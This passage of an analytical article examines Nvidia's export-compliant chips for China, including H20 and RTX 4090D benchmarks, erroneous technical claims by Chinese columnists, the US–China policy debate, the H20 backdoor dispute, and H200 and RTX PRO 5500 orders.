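Ant Group's tests also show that arithmetic capacity becomes the H20's limit when it handles many requests at once. Engineers can speed up text generation by having the chip guess several tokens ahead and then check the guesses together, which uses idle arithmetic units. With one request, guessing four tokens ahead instead of two raised the speed from 43 to 52 tokens a second. With 32 requests per chip, the same change reduced the speed from 675 to 554 tokens a second because the chip had no spare arithmetic capacity.

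*Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (LMSYS, August 2026) contains the most recent result. A server with a later, 141 GB version of the H20 generated 271 tokens a second for a single request, compared with a reported 383.7 on Nvidia's much newer B300. The B300 was only 1.42 times as fast, despite having about 46 times the peak computing power in the number formats used and 1.67 times the memory bandwidth. The H20 team had tuned its software heavily for this job, so the small gap is partly due to software.

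Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* puts the H20 28% behind the top H100 configuration. That figure comes from a single synthetic test, so it is weak evidence of performance in training or inference.

### The RTX 4090D in games and AI tests

The Chinese hardware site Expreview compared the RTX 4090D with the full RTX 4090, and KOC relayed the results in *中國專屬 RTX 4090D 顯卡實測現身,遊戲和 AI 比正常版約慢 6%*. Across 15 games at 4K, the 4090D was on average 5.5% slower without ray tracing (a method of simulating light) and 5.8% slower with it. It was about 6.7% slower in the graphics benchmark 3DMark.

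The gap in AI work was similar. The 4090D was 3% slower overall in the Procyon inference benchmark and about 5% slower in parts of it. In Expreview's Stable Diffusion image tests, it was 10% slower at the smallest image size and about equal at the two larger ones. None of these tests involved training a model.

All but one of these losses were well below the 11% cut in cores. The unchanged memory probably helped, since a card waiting for data gains little from extra cores. Expreview also overclocked the 4090D by 200 MHz, which would recover some of the lost speed.

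### Mistaken claims about the H20

When the US government agreed to let H20 sales resume in July 2025, Asia Times quoted two Chinese columnists who argued that the chip was a trap for China. One correctly put its computing power at 15% of the H100's, but several of their other technical claims were wrong.

The Guangdong-based columnist who gave the 15% figure also said that Nvidia had cut the H20's NVLink from 900 to 400 GB/s, which is the H800's speed. Ant Group, which runs H20s on a very large scale, and TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* both list the full 900 GB/s for the H20.

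Nvidia made 8-bit arithmetic much slower on the H20 than on the H100 but did not remove it. The H20's rated 8-bit speed is 296 trillion operations per second, twice its 16-bit speed, and Liu reports that H20s came within 11% of the 8-bit rating in practice. The same columnist said that Nvidia had "completely deleted" the transformer engine, the H100 feature that speeds up AI models by using 8-bit numbers, but *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) describes 8-bit support as part of that feature.

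The other columnist, who wrote for the technology site 36Kr as "Silicon Rabbit", said that the H20's memory bandwidth of 4.0 TB/s was below the H100's 4.8 TB/s. NVIDIA's H100 datasheet gives 3.35 TB/s for the fastest version listed. The 4.8 TB/s figure is for the H200, according to NVIDIA's page for that chip, so the columnist probably confused the two chips.

Silicon Rabbit's claim that the H20 cannot train trillion-parameter models is partly right, because the chip is a poor choice for the job. But the H20 can do the same 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic that DeepSeek used for training, so the main obstacle is speed. If H20s worked as efficiently as DeepSeek's H800s, 2,048 of them would need about a year to repeat the main stage of DeepSeek-V3's training, and about 13,700 would need 54 days. A trillion-parameter model that, like DeepSeek-V3, used 37 billion parameters per token would need roughly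 the same arithmetic for the same amount of text. A model that used all trillion parameters for every token would need about 27 times as much, and training it on H20s would be impractical for most companies.

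## How did the labels enter the argument over the US–China AI race?

Chinese commentators used the idea behind the labels to argue that buying the chips would harm China. Others in China answered that the country was short of computing power and should buy what it could. Some Americans thought that selling weakened chips would keep Chinese companies dependent on Nvidia at little risk, while others thought the chips were still too powerful to sell. The labels and similar English phrases appeared in these arguments, but there is much less evidence that they influenced what either government decided or what Chinese companies bought.

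### The trap argument in China

Chinese buyers' first reported complaints were practical. In January 2024 Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu planned to order fewer Nvidia chips that year because the company was not offering them its most powerful ones, according to Suo Yanqi's report for Huanqiu, which relayed American press stories. Chinese chips were not far behind the compliant ones, and the companies feared further US restrictions. Demand was nevertheless strong a year later. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter to 27 April 2025 and could not ship another $2.5 billion because of a new licence requirement, according to Asia Times.

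In July 2025, after Washington agreed to let H20 sales resume, the argument turned to strategy. The Guangdong columnist whose technical claims were partly wrong wrote that the US was handing Chinese companies a glass of "poisoned wine". The phrase comes from a Chinese idiom about someone so thirsty that he drinks wine he knows will kill him later. In this comparison, the H20 relieves the shortage of AI chips but later harms Chinese chipmakers by taking away customers they need to improve. Silicon Rabbit, the 36Kr columnist, compared the H20 to a Ferrari with a powerful V12 engine but a downgraded fuel line, gearbox and wheels.

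The Ferrari comparison suits the H800, which had slower links, better than the H20, which had fast links but much less computing power. The error doesn't affect the poisoned wine argument, which requires only that the chip be good enough for Chinese companies to prefer it to Huawei's and weak enough for the US to keep its lead.

US officials openly supported much the same policy that the columnist in Guangdong described, and the two sides disagreed mainly about whether it was a good one. In mid-July 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that the US did not sell China its best, second-best or third-best chips. "The fourth one down, we want to keep China using it," he said, in remarks quoted in China Daily's *US putting its old-generation chips on Chinese table* (2025). The research firm Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* reports that he hoped to "get Chinese developers addicted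 to the American AI stack", meaning Nvidia's chips and the software that runs on them. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, said the policy would "deprive Huawei of having this giant market share in China".

China's commerce ministry replied on 18 July, disputing Lutnick's separate claim that the H20 approval was part of a trade deal over rare-earth magnets, according to the translation in Pekingnology's *U.S. greenlighted H20 chips export on its own initiative, China says* (2025). The ministry said Washington had acted on its own initiative and should abandon its "zero-sum mentality". It did not comment on the chip's quality.

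China Daily, a state-run English-language newspaper, came closest to using the slang officially. On 4 August 2025 it described the H20 as "'customized', if not castrated, for the Chinese market". It argued that the US had lifted the ban only because Chinese companies were making progress with their own chips, and that it wanted to hold back Huawei's Ascend range. This is blunter than anything in the *Global Times* articles, though China Daily was writing largely for foreigners.

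### The H20 security dispute

By then Beijing was also questioning whether the H20 was safe. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip had backdoors, which are hidden ways around a product's security. The regulator cited US lawmakers' call for tracking functions in exported chips, and said American AI experts had disclosed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were mature. Nvidia replied that its products had no backdoors that would allow remote access or control, according to a Reuters story in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper.

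Neither newspaper reported any technical evidence of a backdoor in the H20. The lawmakers' proposal was probably the Chip Security Act, which would make chipmakers verify that each chip stayed at its authorized destination. Rhodium Group noted that recent amendments favoured physical inspections over built-in trackers. The bill gave Beijing a reasonable motive to ask about future chips, but it was not evidence about chips Nvidia had already made. *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, wanted "convincing security proofs" from Nvidia, but it is very hard to prove that a chip contains nothing hidden.

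On 10 August Yuyuan Tantian, the CCTV-linked account that said the H20 was not green, advanced or safe, claimed that a hardware backdoor could allow a "remote shutdown" of Nvidia's chips. It concluded that consumers could choose not to buy them. Its environmental complaint had some basis in regulation. China's main planning agency had introduced energy efficiency rules in 2024 that technically barred H20 installations, according to Rhodium Group, although it was unclear whether they would be enforced.

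Chinese authorities had meanwhile spent several weeks sending companies notices discouraging use of the H20, as Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported on 12 August. The guidance was strongest for government and national security work, but De Zheng (德正, 2026) wrote in *消息人士：中国海关不允许英伟达H200芯片入境*, a DW article based on Reuters reporting, that Beijing had effectively barred H20 sales from August 2025.

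### The argument for buying

Wang and Delach studied the Chinese debate over the H200 in *Acceleration or Autonomy?* as student analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They report that supporters of buying Nvidia's chips argue that China already has the engineers and the uses for AI but lacks computing power. Without better chips, the supporters argue, companies train models more slowly and can serve fewer users.

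Wang and Delach also set out four objections. The US could cut off supplies again, as it did with the H20 in April 2025, after Chinese companies had built systems around the chip. Imports could take customers from Chinese chipmakers. The chips might be insecure. And developers who wrote their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, would find it expensive to move to Huawei's equivalent later.

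Wang and Delach almost certainly misidentify the chip in one of their sources. According to their study, a *People's Daily* interview in July 2025 described the "China-eligible H200" as unable to meet the training needs of trillion-parameter models. But the H20 was the chip in the news that July, Trump did not agree to H200 sales until December 2025, and the study later describes a *People's Daily* interview as being about the H20. The mistake matters because Wang and Delach use the interview to support the case for buying the H200. A remark that the H20 was too weak for the largest models fits the complaint about weakened chips at least as well, and Silicon Rabbit was making the same claim in July.

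### The American argument

Rhodium Group called the Biden administration's approach "freeze-in-place". The US capped the performance of chips available to China at a fixed level, so that its lead would grow as American companies bought better ones. The Trump administration seemed to be moving towards a "sliding scale", in which Nvidia could sell better chips to China as Chinese chips improved. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent made a version of this argument in 2025, saying the H20 could be sold if China already had "an equivalent chip".

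Jensen Huang had been making a similar case for longer. In May 2025 he called the H20 ban deeply painful and said it would cost Nvidia $15 billion in sales, according to Suo's (索) *英伟达CEO:美国对华H20芯片禁令“令人深感痛苦”,限制措施是短视行为* (2025). He said that anyone who expected the ban to cut off China's ability to develop AI was badly uninformed, and that the restrictions would end up helping Chinese technology. In April 2026 he was still arguing that giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

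Huang had a commercial interest, since he thought the Chinese market could be worth $50 billion a year. But Xiao Qian, an AI governance scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, made much the same point in January 2026. She told Li and Li (李、李, 2026), in *施加种种限制,暴露“防华”心态,美有条件“放行”H200芯片*, that a complete blockade had pushed Chinese companies to improve their own chips faster.

A ban on Nvidia's chips gives Huawei more customers, but this case is weakened by Huawei's lack of factories to make enough chips to replace Nvidia's. Rhodium Group cited estimates of Huawei's 2025 production ranging from 200,000 AI chips to 700,000 or more, when Nvidia had already shipped over 3.6 million Blackwell chips that year. In September 2026 Huawei's rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, said the company was limiting foreign sales because it could hardly meet demand at home (Jeong [정], 2026, *中, 美 규제 피해 엔비디아 PC용 GPU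 대량 확보*).

Opponents of the sales thought that even the weakened chips gave China too much. They argued that China could already train good models, and that a large supply of H20s would let companies run those models across the whole economy, including in factories and logistics, where China is already strong. Rhodium Group thought that running models, or inference, might be a more urgent bottleneck for China than training them.

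Trump allowed H20 sales anyway, in return for 15% of the revenue. The B30A, a scaled-down Blackwell chip he had hinted he might also allow, met much stronger resistance. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, calculated that the B30A had more than double the processing power of Huawei's best chip, according to Qianer Liu (2025), in *U.S. to Block Nvidia's Sale of Scaled-Back AI Chips to China*. Nvidia had already sent samples to Chinese customers, who wanted to train language models on large clusters of them. When the White House refused to allow sales in November, Nvidia was still adjusting the design in the hope that officials would reconsider.

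Beijing had by then told Chinese companies not to buy Nvidia's AI chips, but Liu's sources thought it might make an exception for the B30A because the chip could train models. Both governments seem to have judged the B30A by what it could do. Washington rejected it even though Nvidia had cut it down, and Beijing might have allowed it despite the cuts.

### The uncut H200

A month later Trump agreed to sell China the H200, which Nvidia had not weakened. De Zheng put its performance at about six times the H20's. The lowest estimates of the B30A's computing power are roughly the same, so the US had refused a cut-down chip and then approved a full-strength one that was arguably in the same class. But the H200 was older, and Wang and Delach describe the administration's reasoning as "strategic obsolescence", selling China powerful but outdated chips while keeping the newest for the US.

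The US Commerce Department issued the terms on 13 January 2026. An outside laboratory had to test the chips before shipment, and Chinese customers could receive no more than half as many as American customers had bought. Buyers also had to show that they had adequate security and would not use the chips for military purposes. The US government would take 25% of the revenue.

By December 2025, Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s at $27,000 each, or about $54 billion worth, when Nvidia had 700,000 in stock. But in the week of the US approval, Chinese customs officials told import agents that the H200 could not enter the country, and other officials told technology companies to buy it only when necessary. Analysts could not tell whether Beijing wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers or to bargain with Washington.

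Beijing relented a little in July 2026. It wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while still aiming for self-sufficiency (Feng, *Game-changer?*, 2026). Companies had to say how many chips they wanted and why, and the total might be below 200,000 (The Straits Times, *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says*, 2026). On 14 July a senior US official told Congress that exports so far had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). The first deliveries under Chinese import licences followed in August. Each company had a US allowance of up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026).

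Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200, to China in the quarter to 25 October. It then stopped shipping them, and Colette Kress gave no reason. *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, also reports that several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, while around 600,000 more sat in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports. At $27,000 each, $2.4 billion would pay for about 89,000 chips, so most of the stock in Hong Kong was probably not part of that quarter's sales.

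### Orders for the RTX PRO 5500

In August 2026, Nvidia denied planning the product in Sina's "special supply" headline, a language processing unit (LPU), which is a chip for running language models. Nvidia said it had "no China-specific LPU product in our roadmap", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Denies Report it is Rolling Out China AI Chip By Year-End* (2026). The denial is narrower than the headline suggests, since it doesn't rule out another chip designed for Chinese buyers.

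The RTX PRO 5500 workstation card came out the next month. China's industry ministry asked ByteDance, Alibaba and other companies how many they planned to buy and signalled that it might allow the purchases, according to The News International's *China weighs allowing ByteDance, Alibaba to purchase new Nvidia RTX Pro 5500* (2026).

By 20 October, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million cards, worth over $35 billion, and orders from all Chinese customers had passed six million. Reuters' unnamed sources gave these figures in BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). One source said partners might receive only 5% to 10% of what they had asked for. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China's massive $70 billion GPU order* cited a Bloomberg report that about 1% of the order would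 arrive over the next few months. Jeong wrote that orders had passed ten million by early December, while Nvidia planned to make six million cards over one to two years.

These numbers probably exaggerate real demand. A company that expects to receive a small fraction of its order has good reason to ask for far more than it needs, and nothing in the reports suggests that buyers have paid for all these cards. Still, interest was much stronger than in the previous year. Chinese companies had then shown little interest in the similar RTX 6000D because they hoped Washington would allow something better, according to Stan (2026) in *Nvidia blames "outdated" curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s*, but that hope had since faded.

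The companies wanted the new cards mainly for inference. But Jeong, citing The Information, reported that ByteDance and others had found in early tests that they could link large numbers of the cards to train small models, though this used more electricity than training on data centre chips. Chinese companies had also been renting Nvidia's best chips through foreign data centres, but on 16 November the US began requiring licences for chips going to centres that supply those companies with large amounts of computing power. By 2 December Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to Chinese chips, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026).

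### Did the labels change any decision?

When Chinese officials publicly explained why they were discouraging the H20, they cited security and did not use the slang. China Daily called the chip "castrated" four days after the regulator summoned Nvidia, so the word helped justify a policy already under way.

The best evidence that language affected policy concerns Lutnick's boast about selling China the fourth-best chip. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that senior Chinese leaders had found his remarks insulting and that officials had then looked for ways to restrict purchases of the H20. The report relied on unnamed sources and concerned an American official's words rather than the Chinese labels. Still, it suggests that resentment at being offered inferior goods, which both labels can express, reached people who could act on it.

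But resentment can't explain most of what followed. Beijing also restricted the full-strength H200, and the telecoms commentator Xiang Ligang told Li and Li that the conditions on that chip were a way of "insulting" China. Chinese companies largely passed over one reduced card in 2025, then ordered millions of another export-compliant card in 2026. Technology writers kept using the same label throughout.
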